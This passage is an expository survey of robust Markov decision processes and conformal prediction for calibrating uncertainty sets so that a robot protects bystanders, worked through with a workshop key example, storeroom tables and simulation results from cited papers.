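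If someone looks only in the tray and loses 8 when the key is elsewhere, their largest expected loss is 8 over the ball and 7.04 over the worker's behaviours. If they look only in the lock, the largest expected loss is the same over both sets, because the worker fully controls whether the key is there.

### Sizing the ball from records

Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, compare ways of choosing the radius so that the set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. The standard choice rests on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true value. For a state and action with n recorded transitions, the radius is

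ψ = √((2/n) · log(S·A·2^S / δ)),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions.

Their worked example has three states, one action and ten recorded transitions, with counts of 3, 2 and 5. Suppose these count the shifts on which the key ended up on the hook, in the tray and in the lock. With δ = 0.1, the radius is about 1.05, and the maximum distance between two distributions is 2. The ball therefore allows about 0.52 of the probability to move, which is enough to reduce the probability of any one place to zero. Someone who looks only in the lock could lose the full 8, as if the robot had recorded nothing. After a thousand shifts with the same proportions, the radius is about 0.105, and every distribution in the ball gives the lock a probability of at least about 45%.

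The term 2^S makes the amount of data needed for a given radius grow roughly in proportion to the number of states. With 100 states, 4 actions and a radius of 0.2, the formula requires about 3,900 observations of each action in each state, or 1.6 million in total. A designer who knows the physical effects of every action only needs to estimate the worker's choices. If the worker has two options in each state and does not react to the robot's current action, the same inequality requires about 415 observations per state, or 41,000 in total. The same radius also holds for the transition distributions, because two policies never produce transition distributions further apart than the policies themselves.

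Petrik and Russell's second method uses a credible region, a set that holds a stated share of the posterior probability:

1. Start with a prior over transition distributions and update it on the records.
2. Draw many distributions from the posterior and use their average as the centre.
3. Measure each draw's distance from the centre, and choose the smallest radius that covers the required share of the draws.

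In the example, the prior adds one imaginary observation to each count, so the region is centred on the probabilities 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. To keep the total chance of an error below 10% over three states, each region must hold about 96.7% of the posterior. This gives a radius of about 0.62, so under every model in the region, the key is in the lock at least 15% of the time.

### Safe sets that may not contain the truth

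If the set contains the true distribution, the worst-case score of a policy is a lower bound on what the policy will achieve. Petrik and Russell argue that this condition is stronger than necessary, because it makes the bound valid for every policy and value function at once, but the robot will follow only one policy. The set only needs to contain some distribution that is at least as bad as the true one for that policy's value function.

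Suppose the robot cares only about the person who looks in the lock. Under the posterior, the chance of finding the key there is at least 0.22 with probability 96.7%. A set containing a single distribution, with 0.22 on the lock, therefore gives a safe lower bound, although that distribution is almost certainly wrong. But if the distribution puts the remaining 0.78 on the hook, it greatly overstates the chance that someone who looks only on the hook will find the key.

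A set that protects several people needs a sufficiently pessimistic member for each of them. The corresponding lower limits for the hook and the tray are about 0.11 and 0.06. No single distribution can be this pessimistic about all three places, because its probabilities must sum to 1. The smallest ball that contains a suitable member for each person has a radius of about 0.40.

| Way of choosing the set | Radius | Lowest chance that the key is in the lock | Largest expected loss for someone who looks only there |
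|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding ball | 1.05 | 0 | 8 |
| Credible region | 0.62 | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| Ball fitted to the three goals | 0.40 | 0.22 | 6.2 |

The true chance in the example is 0.5, which gives an expected loss of 4.

In a longer task, the relevant value function depends on the robot's policy, which in turn depends on the set. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, called RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), deals with this circularity by repetition:

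1. Start a list with one guessed value function.
2. For each state and action, build the smallest ball that is safe for every value function on the list.
3. Find the best worst-case policy for these balls, and compute its value function.
4. Stop if the balls are also safe for this value function. Otherwise add it to the list and return to step 2.

The loop may never end, so the designer can set a limit and use credible regions wherever the test still fails.

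Petrik and Russel first tested the method on a single transition to five states worth 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets. A bound with 95% confidence should fail about 5% of the time. The RSVF bounds did, while the Hoeffding and credible-region bounds never failed, so they were more cautious than necessary. In two longer tasks, no method's bounds failed, so even RSVF was too cautious there. An earlier version of the method, in Russel and Petrik's *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), gave bounds on a pest-control task that were almost twice as tight as the credible region's. They attribute the remaining caution partly to adding up the chances of error over all states.

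These failure rates are for a correct prior, because the researchers drew the true single-transition probabilities from the same prior their method used. A designer who models a stranger cannot be sure that the prior is correct.

### Other shapes

A plain L1 ball gives errors about harmless and disastrous outcomes the same weight. The worst case in a ball of radius ψ can lower the expected value by at most ψ/2 times the gap between the best and worst outcomes. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) weights each outcome's error by how far its value lies from the middle of the range, so moving probability to or from an extreme outcome uses up more of the radius. On RiverSwim, a standard test in which an agent swims against a current, weighting raised the return guaranteed by a 95% credible region from 2,278 to 21,591, but raised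 the return guaranteed by a Hoeffding ball only from 490 to 655. The weights come from one value function, so bystanders with different goals may need different weights.

The likelihood rule can also define a region around an estimate. If the worker has never taken the key home in ten shifts, a likelihood-ratio threshold of 0.15 still allows a chance of up to 17% that the worker will. Some other sets limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence of each candidate from the estimate. If the estimate gives an outcome zero probability, such a set excludes that outcome however large its radius, so the robot would never plan for it. Petrik and Russell note that likelihood-based sets require complex modelling and lack guarantees for small samples.

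Wasserstein sets account for how far probability moves as well as how much of it moves. A key found one metre from the expected place counts as a smaller error than a key in another building. This suits cases where bystanders' losses grow with that distance. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2021) describes these sets as harder to compute with.

### Sets of distributions over models

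A designer may know how likely some transition probabilities are, as well as which ones are possible. For instance, they may be 90% sure that the worker uses the hook between 40% and 60% of the time, and have no idea otherwise. A distributionally robust MDP can use this information because its uncertainty set contains probability distributions over transition models. Huan Xu and Shie Mannor proposed the approach, and *Distributionally Robust Counterpart in Markov Decision Processes* (Yu and Xu, 2015) extended it to more general combinations of nested or separate regions.

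In the example, someone who looks only in the lock has an expected loss of 8q. The worst distribution puts 90% weight on q = 0.6 and 10% on q = 1, so the expected loss is 0.9 × 4.8 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.12. A robust MDP that allowed every q from 0 to 1 would give a worst-case expected loss of 8, and one that allowed only the inner range would give 4.8.

The loss at q = 0.64, the average under the worst distribution, is also 5.12. Grand-Clément proves that the distribution can always be replaced by its average in this way if the model is redrawn at every step and the robot never sees the draw. The problem then reduces to an ordinary robust MDP over the possible averages.

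But a bystander's habits usually persist. If a worker either always uses the hook or never does, watching for one evening shows which. A robot that plans with an average of q = 0.5 treats each evening as an independent coin toss and ignores that evidence. Grand-Clément notes that planning for a model that is drawn once and then fixed is intractable in general, even with two possible models.

### When the worst case can change from day to day

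Most robust MDPs also let the worst case vary more than a real person would. Their sets are (s, a)-rectangular, so Nature can choose the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. They are called rectangular because a rectangle contains every combination of its allowed x and y values.

Suppose a robot has to block one storeroom on each of two days, and anyone who needs the blocked room that day loses 8. If the robot blocks a different room each day, a bystander who needs the same room on both days loses at most 8. With a rectangular uncertainty set, the worst-case loss is 16, because the set includes a bystander who needs the first room on the first day and the second room on the second. Requiring Nature to choose only once doesn't reduce this loss, because the two days are different states and the set already contains that combination of needs.

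This can make the robot treat people worse. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 20 for blocking the same room twice and 19 for switching rooms, because switching requires moving some boxes.

| Plan | Task value | Largest loss with one fixed need | Largest loss over the rectangular set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a different room each day | 19 | 8 | 16 |
| Block the same room twice | 20 | 16 | 16 |

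With a fixed need, the worst-case scores are 11 for switching rooms and 4 for blocking the same room twice, so the robot switches. The extra caution of the rectangular set lowers the score for switching to 3, which hides the benefit of sharing the burden. Blocking the same room twice still scores 4, so the robot does that and puts the whole burden on whoever needs that room.

Researchers accept rectangular sets because they make planning tractable. The robot can find the worst case in each state separately and combine the results, and Grand-Clément shows that each round of calculation multiplies the error by at most the discount factor. With a general set, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems of that kind.

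### Linking the choices, and the cost

Several kinds of set restrict how freely Nature can combine its choices. An s-rectangular set can link the probabilities for different actions in the same state, and *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives fast methods for such sets. However, an s-rectangular set still treats the two days separately, so its count is also 16.

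An r-rectangular set builds all the transition probabilities from a few shared factors, such as one unknown distribution over which room the worker needs. This gives the correct loss of 8 when the robot switches rooms. But according to Grand-Clément, evaluating a policy can be NP-hard even with a single factor if the reward depends on the next state. It does here, because the loss depends on which room the worker turns out to need. If the reward does not depend on the next state, the problem is tractable, but the worst case is the same as for an (s, a)-rectangular set.

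Another approach, the "lightning does not strike twice" model, lets Nature depart from the estimated probabilities at most k times. The calculation needs only k + 1 copies of each state, one for each number of departures so far. If the estimate is that nobody needs either room, k = 1 gives the right loss for switching rooms. But it gives a loss of 8 for blocking the same room twice, when a person with a fixed need would lose 16. Setting k = 2 corrects that figure but makes the loss for switching rooms wrong. The model also assumes that the robot knows how many departures have already happened, but a robot that blocks a door may never find out whether anyone wanted to go through it.

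Some recent methods limit the total distance from the estimate across all states. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result for evaluating a policy does not apply to such sets. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reports polynomial-time evaluation for the L1 version and describes a more general method that finds the exact worst case "at significant computational cost".

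For people with lasting goals, the simplest option is to keep a list of complete bystander models. Evaluating one plan then takes one calculation per model, as in the storeroom table. Finding the best plan is harder. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding even a nearly optimal policy for a finite list of models is NP-hard in general. A designer with four models and three actions can still check every combination.

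The designer can also combine a list with rectangular balls. The list contains the possible goals, and each goal has its own ball for things that change from day to day, such as how careful the person is. Evaluating a plan takes one robust calculation per goal, and Nature can no longer change the person's goal from one day to the next.

### Sets built from other agents' policies

Researchers in robust multi-agent learning face the same choice about where to put the uncertainty. In a robust Markov game, several agents act at once, and each judges its policy by the worst case over its own uncertainty set. The standard set has a separate ball for every combination of the agents' actions. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the transition probabilities over the other agents' policies and draws one ball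 around the result. The paper cites evidence from behavioural economics that people are cautious about the overall outcome of others' actions, not about each possible action separately.

The order of averaging over the other agents' actions and taking the worst case matters, as a small example in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) shows. The other agents choose between two equally likely actions, one leading to a state worth 0 and the other to a state worth 1. Nature may move up to half of the probability. With a ball for each action, the worst-case values are 0 and 1/2, which average 1/4. If the average comes first, each state has probability 1/2, and Nature can move the better state's half to the worse state, for a value of 0.

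Averaging first has an advantage for a bystander set, because moving half of the probability to the bad state also covers the case where the others always choose the bad action. The separate balls treat the other agents' policies as known and allow only for errors about what their actions lead to. However, the single ball also contains outcomes that no policy could produce, such as the key never reaching the tray.

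Averaging first also reduces the amount of data required. With separate balls, earlier guarantees needed samples in proportion to the number of action combinations, which is over a million for ten agents with four actions each. Shi and colleagues' guarantee depends instead on the sum of the agents' action counts, which is 40 in this example. Wang's later guarantee for the standard set depends only on the largest action count, which is 4, but the number of samples it needs grows faster with the number of steps and the accuracy required. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, Wang's comparison implies that this guarantee needs fewer samples only when there are about ten or more such agents, for a task with ten steps, balls that let Nature move a tenth of the probability, and an allowed error of 1 in a total reward of at most 10. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*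 (2026) extends Shi and colleagues' sets to environments with too many states to list.

*Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines uncertainty directly over the other agents' behaviour. Each agent plans for the worst behaviour within a set centred on what the others do at equilibrium. If the set's radius is zero, the result is a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent responds as well as possible to what the others do. If the radius is large enough, each agent chooses the strategy that is safest whatever the others do. This set is closer to a set of bystander policies than a ball of transition probabilities is. But it is centred on an equilibrium among agents who all plan this way, and the people who use a workshop may not plan like that.

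## Calibrating the set when bystanders react to the agent

A credible region is only as reliable as its prior, and a Hoeffding ball is often too large to be useful. Conformal prediction is a third way to choose the radius. It takes a model that forecasts what people will do and sets the radius from the model's errors on recorded behaviour, so the model need not be accurate.

### Turning forecast errors into a radius

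Suppose a robot shares a workshop with people who walk from the door to the cupboard, and it forecasts each person's path before it moves. The designer sets aside N recorded visits that played no part in building the forecasting model. For each visit, the designer measures the largest distance at any moment between where the model put the person and where the person actually was. This distance is the visit's score. The designer then chooses a miscoverage rate ε, sorts the scores, and takes as the radius r the k-th smallest, where

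k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. The uncertainty set is a tube around the forecast, containing every path that stays within r of it throughout. To stay safe whichever path in the tube the person takes, the robot adds r to the distance it would otherwise keep from the forecast.

With ε = 0.1 and eight recordings, k = ⌈8.1⌉ = 9, but there is no ninth score, so no finite radius is large enough. With nine recordings, k is still 9, and the radius is the largest error. With nineteen, k is 18, and the radius is the second-largest error.

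Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, give a short proof that the rule works. It assumes that the visits are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new visit's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. With nine recordings, the new score is the largest of the ten with probability 1/10, and otherwise the person stays inside the tube. With eight recordings, that probability is 1/9, which exceeds ε. The proof does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. A poor model makes large errors and so produces a wide tube, but the coverage is still at least 90%.

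That 90% is an average over all the sets of recordings the designer might have collected. Any one set of nine has a 13% chance of giving true coverage below 80%. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) therefore uses a stricter guarantee that holds for the recordings in hand with probability at least 1 − δ. For 90% coverage with δ = 0.05, the designer needs at least 29 recordings, because the largest of n scores gives less than 90% coverage with probability 0.9ⁿ.

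### When people respond to the robot

Suppose the designer made the recordings while the robot stood by the wall, and people walked almost straight to the cupboard. The prediction errors are small, so the robot plans with a narrow tube around the predicted paths and drives close to them. People now swerve to avoid the robot, and many of them leave the tube. The old recordings no longer represent people's behaviour because the tube's radius changed the robot's policy, which changed how people move. This is a policy-induced distribution shift. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls it a "chicken-and-egg" problem, since new recordings lead to a new radius, which changes the policy again.

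The shift can make a tube too wide as well as too narrow. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that cross each other's paths, and calibrated the tubes only once, from 1,000 recordings. With two vehicles, only 0.3% of positions fell outside the tubes, against a target of 15%, and the extra caution sometimes caused deadlock. With three vehicles, all planning with tubes, 40.4% of positions fell outside, against a target of 10%.

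A follow-up paper, *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026), constructs a case where the safety margin causes the failure. A controller must keep a quantity above zero, but its model predicts that pushing up raises the quantity when it actually lowers it. During calibration the controller always pushes down, which happens to be safe. The designer then measures the model's error and adds a matching margin. The margin makes the controller push up when the quantity is near zero, which drives the quantity below zero, and a larger margin makes the controller push up harder.

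### Enlarging the radius before each change of plan

The method in the 2025 paper limits how far people's behaviour can shift each time the robot changes its plan. It assumes that the system is Lipschitz continuous, which means that a small change in anyone's position or in the robot's controls changes the next positions by at most a fixed multiple. For a person with the same intentions, it follows that

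largest change in the person's path ≤ β × largest change in the robot's controls,

where β depends on those multiples and on the number of time steps. The robot then works in rounds:

1. Start with a radius so large that the resulting plan is known to be safe with probability at least 1 − ε.
2. Carry out the plan many times, record people's paths, and compute the conformal radius q for this plan.
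3. Find the smallest new radius r′ that is at least q + β × the largest difference in controls between the current plan and the plan for r′.
4. Plan against the tube of radius r′ and return to step 2.

Changing the plan can increase a person's forecast error by at most the amount added in step 3. So if q was large enough for the old plan, r′ is large enough for the new one. This guarantee is available before the robot tries the new plan on anyone.

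Step 3 is circular, because the new plan depends on r′. The robot can search for r′ by solving the planning problem repeatedly. A quicker method assumes that the plan's controls change by at most L times the change in radius. Writing κ for β × L and r for the current radius, the new radius is

- (q + κr)/(1 + κ) if q is at most r,
- (q − κr)/(1 − κ) if q is larger than r.

The second formula requires κ to be below 1. Otherwise, people's behaviour might shift at least as fast as the radius grows, and the radius might never be large enough to cover the shift.

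In an invented example, when the workshop robot plans with a radius of r centimetres, 90% of people stay within 100 − 0.25r centimetres of the forecast, because they swerve more when the robot passes closer. The designer does not know this formula but can measure the 90% distance for each plan the robot carries out. The table compares simple recalibration, which sets the next radius to q, with the method above at κ = 0.3.

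| Round | Radius, simple recalibration | Radius needed | Radius, enlarged | Radius needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 87.5 | 84.6 | 78.8 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 78.1 | 80.2 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

Both radii approach 80 centimetres, but the one from simple recalibration is too small in rounds 1 and 3. The enlarged radius is never too small, because the designer's upper limit of 0.3 exceeds the true sensitivity of 0.25. If the designer had guessed a limit of 0.1, the robot would have used a radius of 63.6 centimetres in round 1, when it needed 84.1.

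Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that, apart from errors due to limited data, the radius converges if κ is below 1/3 and a stable radius exists. If those errors are at most C in each round, the radius ends up within C/(1 − 3κ) of the stable value, or 10C when κ = 0.3. The safety guarantee for each round does not depend on convergence, but it has its own chance δ of failing, so a designer who wants 95% confidence that it holds throughout twenty rounds needs a δ of about 0.0025 in each.

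### A simulated pedestrian and simulated drones

In the first of the paper's two case studies, a car drives past a pedestrian who moves away from it. The forecast leaves out this reaction by design. Each round used 1,000 runs with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. With these values, the stricter guarantee requires the 939th smallest score instead of the 901st.

With the enlarged radius, coverage stayed at the 90% target while the radius shrank to about 0.78 in the simulation's units. With simple recalibration, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius stopped changing. Calibrating once gave a radius of about 0.54 and plans that scored better on the planner's objective, but almost every pedestrian left the tube.

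The second study put one drone among five others. The radius fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and about 1.0 after five, and coverage stayed above 90%. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues set κ to 0.6, so their convergence theorem did not apply. But while a radius is only shrinking, the same proof limits the remaining distance to 2κ/(1 + κ) = 0.75 times its previous value, plus the calibration error. This may explain why the radius settled. The study is a weak test of safety because no collisions occurred under any of the four methods compared. The researchers attribute this to the other drones having already learned to avoid collisions in training.

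Finding a useful value of β is harder than either study suggests. The paper's formula for β grows roughly exponentially with the number of steps. In the 50-step pedestrian simulation, it gives about 190 even if the car and the pedestrian always stay at least 0.8 apart. With that β, changing the car's velocity by 0.01 at every step would add 1.9 to the radius, more than twice its final value, even though the change moves the car by at most 0.05.

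Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest estimating the sensitivity from data instead, by comparing people's paths under plans for several radii and taking the steepest change. The chance that this estimate is too low reduces the overall confidence. Collecting the data also means carrying out plans not yet known to be safe, unless the designer uses a simulation.

The number of runs is another obstacle. A robot that meets one worker a day would need nearly three years to collect 1,000 runs. The method also treats the runs in a round as independent, but a worker who meets the same robot every day will learn what to expect from it.

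### Recalibrating until behaviour settles

Binny and Dixit guarantee safety only at the end of an iterative process, so they don't need a sensitivity bound while it runs. In each round, the robot collects recordings under its current policy, recalculates the radius, and moves the radius it uses most of the way to the new value. The rounds end when the radius stops changing. The recordings then come from the policy the robot will keep using, so the ordinary conformal guarantee applies. The process is guaranteed to converge if the sensitivity of the radius to behaviour, multiplied by the sensitivity of behaviour to the radius, is below 1.

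In the two-vehicle simulation, splitting 1,000 recordings into four rounds of 250, instead of using them all at once, raised the share of successful trips from 90.5% to 96.5%, but collisions rose from none to 0.5%. With three vehicles, the share of positions outside the tubes fell from 40.4% to 11.0%, close to the 10% target. When the researchers ran more rounds, however, the radii began to change again, which they took to mean that the equilibrium was unstable. A designer who stops when the radius seems steady may therefore stop too early.

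Huang and colleagues carry out the rounds in simulation, before the robot moves. The robot makes a plan, simulates people reacting to it, measures the forecast errors, and plans again with the new radii. This takes about a second or less and avoids exposing real people to a robot using a badly chosen radius. In tests with ten simulated people, the tubes contained 93% of their paths over the next five time steps, compared with 85% for an older method calibrated on people walking without a robot. Both methods exceeded the guaranteed minimum of 75%.

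One round of simulation gave the same coverage as ten. Huang and colleagues think this is because the same program, ORCA, controlled the simulated people in both the calibration and the tests, and they expect real people to be harder to predict. The guarantee also weakens quickly in a crowd, because the 5% chances of error for each person at each time step add up. For ten people and five steps, the upper bound on the probability of a collision is 2.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

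### Reusing old recordings

Old recordings can still be useful if some of them resemble what the robot will do next. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) weights each recording by how much more often its situation and action occur under the new policy than under the old one. The method was tested on 192 short movements of a physical robot arm, resampled to favour larger movements. Under the strongest shift, sets meant to cover 90% of outcomes covered only 55%. Weighting raised this to 91%, but 500 weighted recordings carried only as much information as about 73 unweighted ones.

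The method assumes that the same action in the same situation always leads to the same range of outcomes. The assumption would fail in the workshop if people came to trust the robot and stopped swerving. Weighting also cannot help if the robot never passed close to anyone in the old recordings.

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) deal with changes that depend on something the agent can observe, such as traffic density. They train a model to generate artificial recordings for the current density, and enlarge the radius to allow for the model's errors. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) uses calibration to find a policy with an acceptable risk, whereas the usual approach fits a set to a policy already chosen.

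### Teams of robots

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) extends the enlarged-radius method to teams of cooperating robots that calibrate their safety margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors are not independent. The method therefore gives each type of robot one score per mission. If one of five robots is allowed to exceed its margin, the score is the second largest of their five errors.

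Each new margin must be at least the conformal radius plus a sensitivity coefficient times the overall change in the team's margins. If no margins meet this condition, the team returns to its initial margins, which the designer must already know to be safe. In a simulation of ground and aerial robots moving in formation, coverage stayed above the 90% target. It fell below the target when the coefficients were set to zero. Coverage for the aerial robots also fell below the target when each robot updated its own margin without allowing for changes in the others'.

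The coefficients in that simulation were 9.4 and 10.3. When the coefficients are above 1, a margin can shrink but never grow, and here it could close at most about a tenth of the gap to the conformal radius in each round. Cherenson and Panagou derived much smaller coefficients, 0.11 and 0.32, for another task in which robots carry a load together. They used the robots' control rules and known limits on the disturbances, but a designer has no comparable description of the people in a workshop.

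### People outside the tube and options outside the recordings

Coverage is an average over visits, so the same person can be outside the tube every time. Suppose 95% of visits are by people who stay within half a metre of the forecast, and 5% are by a wheelchair user whose route is two metres away from it. A radius of half a metre meets a 90% target without ever covering the wheelchair user. The designer can calibrate separately for each group, but then needs at least nine recordings of each group to get a finite radius at ε = 0.1, and has to know which group a new visitor belongs to.

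The scores also measure only where people go, not what they want or could have done. Suppose the robot parks in front of the cupboard so often that workers give up trying to reach it. If the designer retrains the forecasting model on new recordings, as Binny and Dixit do in one version of their method, the model will predict that the workers stay at their benches. The errors will fall almost to zero and the tube will shrink, although the workers have lost the use of the cupboard.

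The method would come closer to protecting options if the designer instead scored how much longer each worker took to fetch the key than the model predicted, and calibrated a limit on that delay. This would help workers who still try to fetch the key, but those who have given up would produce no scores. To protect them, the designer has to include the goal of reaching the cupboard in the uncertainty set, even if nobody pursues it in the recordings.

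## Choosing how large the set should be

Every way of building an uncertainty set requires the designer to choose a number, such as a share of the posterior, a likelihood cut-off, a radius or a miscoverage rate. The workshop key example is simple enough to show the effects of that choice. The table gives the score the robot earns with each of four progressively larger sets, depending on which bystander model is true. The averages use the original weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05.

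| Uncertainty set | Choice | A true | B true | C true | D true | Average score | Average loss to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | keep | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| {A, B} | hook | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| {A, B, C} | return | 6 | 6 | 6 | −2 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| {A, B, C, D} | keep | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 6.4 | 3.6 |

If the worker who looks everywhere comes, the four sets earn 2, 9, 6 and 2. The second set does best in that case and on average, although it leaves out two people who might come.

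### Two costs of width

The first drawback of a larger set is needless sacrifice. When the designer adds model C, the robot walks to the office instead of using the hook. It scores 5 points more than it would with the hook if C is true and 3 points fewer otherwise, so its average score falls by 1.8. The bystanders' average loss drops from 1.6 to 0.4, but the robot gives up 3 points of task value to save them 1.2.

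The second drawback, seen earlier with model D, is that once every action has the same largest loss, the robot can no longer use the set to tell which action is safer. Adding model D still raises the average score from 5.6 to 6.4, because the robot recovers 4 points of task value, even though the average loss to bystanders grows ninefold. A designer who tuned the set on average score alone would mistake this change for an improvement. It is safer to list the largest loss for each available action and check that these losses differ.

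An agent that vetoes dangerous actions, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, fails differently when its set is too wide, by rejecting every action. In the workshop, it would stand still holding the key, which is no better for the workers than keeping the key on purpose.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues measured this trade-off in a simulated bandit problem, where an agent chooses among ten arms up to 25 times per episode. Each arm has ten visible yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at the start. An arm's reward is the number of listed features it has, plus random noise. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The limit is about equal to the best arm's average reward, so the arms with the highest average rewards are also the most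 likely to exceed it.

A guardrail forbids any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold. The researchers used the highest chance under any list that the relative-weight rule keeps as the estimate. They compared this guardrail with one that averaged over all 1,024 lists and one that knew the true list, running 10,000 episodes at several thresholds.

With α near 0, the set was large and the guardrail rejected almost every arm. There were few explosions and little reward, even at lenient thresholds, because the most pessimistic list usually overstates the danger. With α near 1, the guardrail rejected very little and explosions were frequent. Reward rose with the extra risk up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 and high α it began to fall, because explosions ended episodes early. At middling values of α, the results resembled those of plain averaging, sometimes with less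 reward and more explosions, and sometimes the opposite.

Even the guardrail with access to the truth allowed many explosions at a threshold of 0.1. If every choice carries a 10% risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 choices is 93%. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a threshold of about 0.2% per choice, however well the designer has chosen the set.

In a second test, the agent picked arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers recorded how often the estimated risk exceeded the true risk. At larger values of α, it did so far more often than the theory guarantees. But this was because of the safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. Part of the reason may be that at the start, when all lists are equally likely, α = 0.1 keeps only ten of the 1,024 lists. A designer who checks how often a set's estimates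 are high enough should look separately at the actions that could do the most harm.

### A fixed target

The simplest policy is to fix a conventional coverage level, such as 95%, and accept whatever set it produces. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (*Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, 2017) call such methods "open loop" because the designer picks the level without looking at the data or the decision. They see no reason why 90%, 95% or 99% should lead to good results, and in their investment example these levels gave very cautious portfolios.

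In the workshop, the level is not consistently related to how cautious the robot is. Under the share rule, raising β from 0.90 to 0.96 makes the robot keep the key instead of returning it.

### Measuring what each size costs

Conformal risk control finds a set that meets an acceptable level of risk chosen in advance. *Calibrating Decision Robustness via Inverse Conformal Risk Control* (Zhou and Zhu, 2026) instead estimates the risk of a given set, so the designer can do this for every size and compare the results. The risks it estimates are miscoverage, which is how often the truth falls outside the set, and regret, which is how far the robot's score falls short of the best score that any action would have earned, given what actually happened.

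For n records and a loss that can never exceed M, the estimate is

(sum of the recorded losses + M)/(n + 1).

This is equivalent to adding one imaginary record with the largest possible loss. If the records and the next case are exchangeable, the estimate is on average at least as high as the true expected loss.

Suppose the designer has records of who came on 20 shifts: nobody on ten, a type-B worker on six, a type-C worker on three and the supervisor on one. The largest possible regret is 12, for returning the key when the supervisor comes. The same formula works for the loss to bystanders, which is at most 8.

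| Uncertainty set | Choice | Estimated miscoverage | Estimated regret | Estimated loss to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | keep | 52% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| {A, B} | hook | 24% | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| {A, B, C} | return | 10% | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| {A, B, C, D} | keep | 5% | 3.1 | 3.8 |

Zhou and Zhu discard any size that another size beats on both miscoverage and regret, which here removes {A} and {A, B, C}. A designer who cared most about coverage would then choose all four models, and the robot would treat people exactly as if it expected nobody. That choice is a mistake because, as the last column shows, a set can cover a person's goal without protecting it. A designer of bystander sets should therefore compare regret with the loss to bystanders instead of with miscoverage.

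Zhou and Zhu describe a smooth trade-off in which widening the set always lowers miscoverage and never lowers regret. They prove this under the assumption that a wider set never reduces the decision's expected loss, and they give an example where the assumption fails. An outcome is +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 otherwise, and the narrow set contains only −1. The decision-maker prepares for −1 and has an average loss of 3.85. When the set contains both outcomes, the decision-maker chooses the midpoint and the loss is 1. The assumption also fails in the workshop, where regret falls when B joins the set and again when D does. The estimates remain valid, but the designer can't assume that a larger set is beneficial.

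Choosing a size because its estimated risk is low makes that estimate too optimistic. Zhou and Zhu therefore split the records at random, using one part to choose the size and the other to estimate its risk. They tested the method on four standard problems, including stock control and route planning. Three ways of aiming for 95% coverage all kept miscoverage low but had high regret, while the new method chose sizes close to the best balance between the two for a stated preference.

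The method gives the designer a basis for the choice, but someone must know who came on each recorded shift and what they wanted. Twenty shifts are also far too few. Under Zhou and Zhu's error formula, the regret estimates in the table could be off by 4.7 at 95% confidence, which is more than any difference between them. Reducing the possible error to 0.5 would take about 1,160 shifts. If a bystander could lose 800 instead of 8, the imaginary record alone would add 38 to every 20-shift estimate of their loss.

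### Buying steadiness with a little reward

Gotoh and colleagues choose the set's size based on the average result and how much results vary. For each amount of robustness, they estimate both by resampling the records many times, and the designer picks a point on the resulting curve.

Adding a small amount of robustness to a plan that has none provably reduces the variance of the reward by much more than it changes the average, as long as the reward is a smooth, concave function of the decision. This is because planning for the worst case near an estimate is almost the same as maximising the average minus a small multiple of the variance. In an investment problem with ten assets and 50 months of data, one setting reduced the variance by 42% and expected utility by only 0.07%. Choosing the setting with the highest average would have meant using no robustness.

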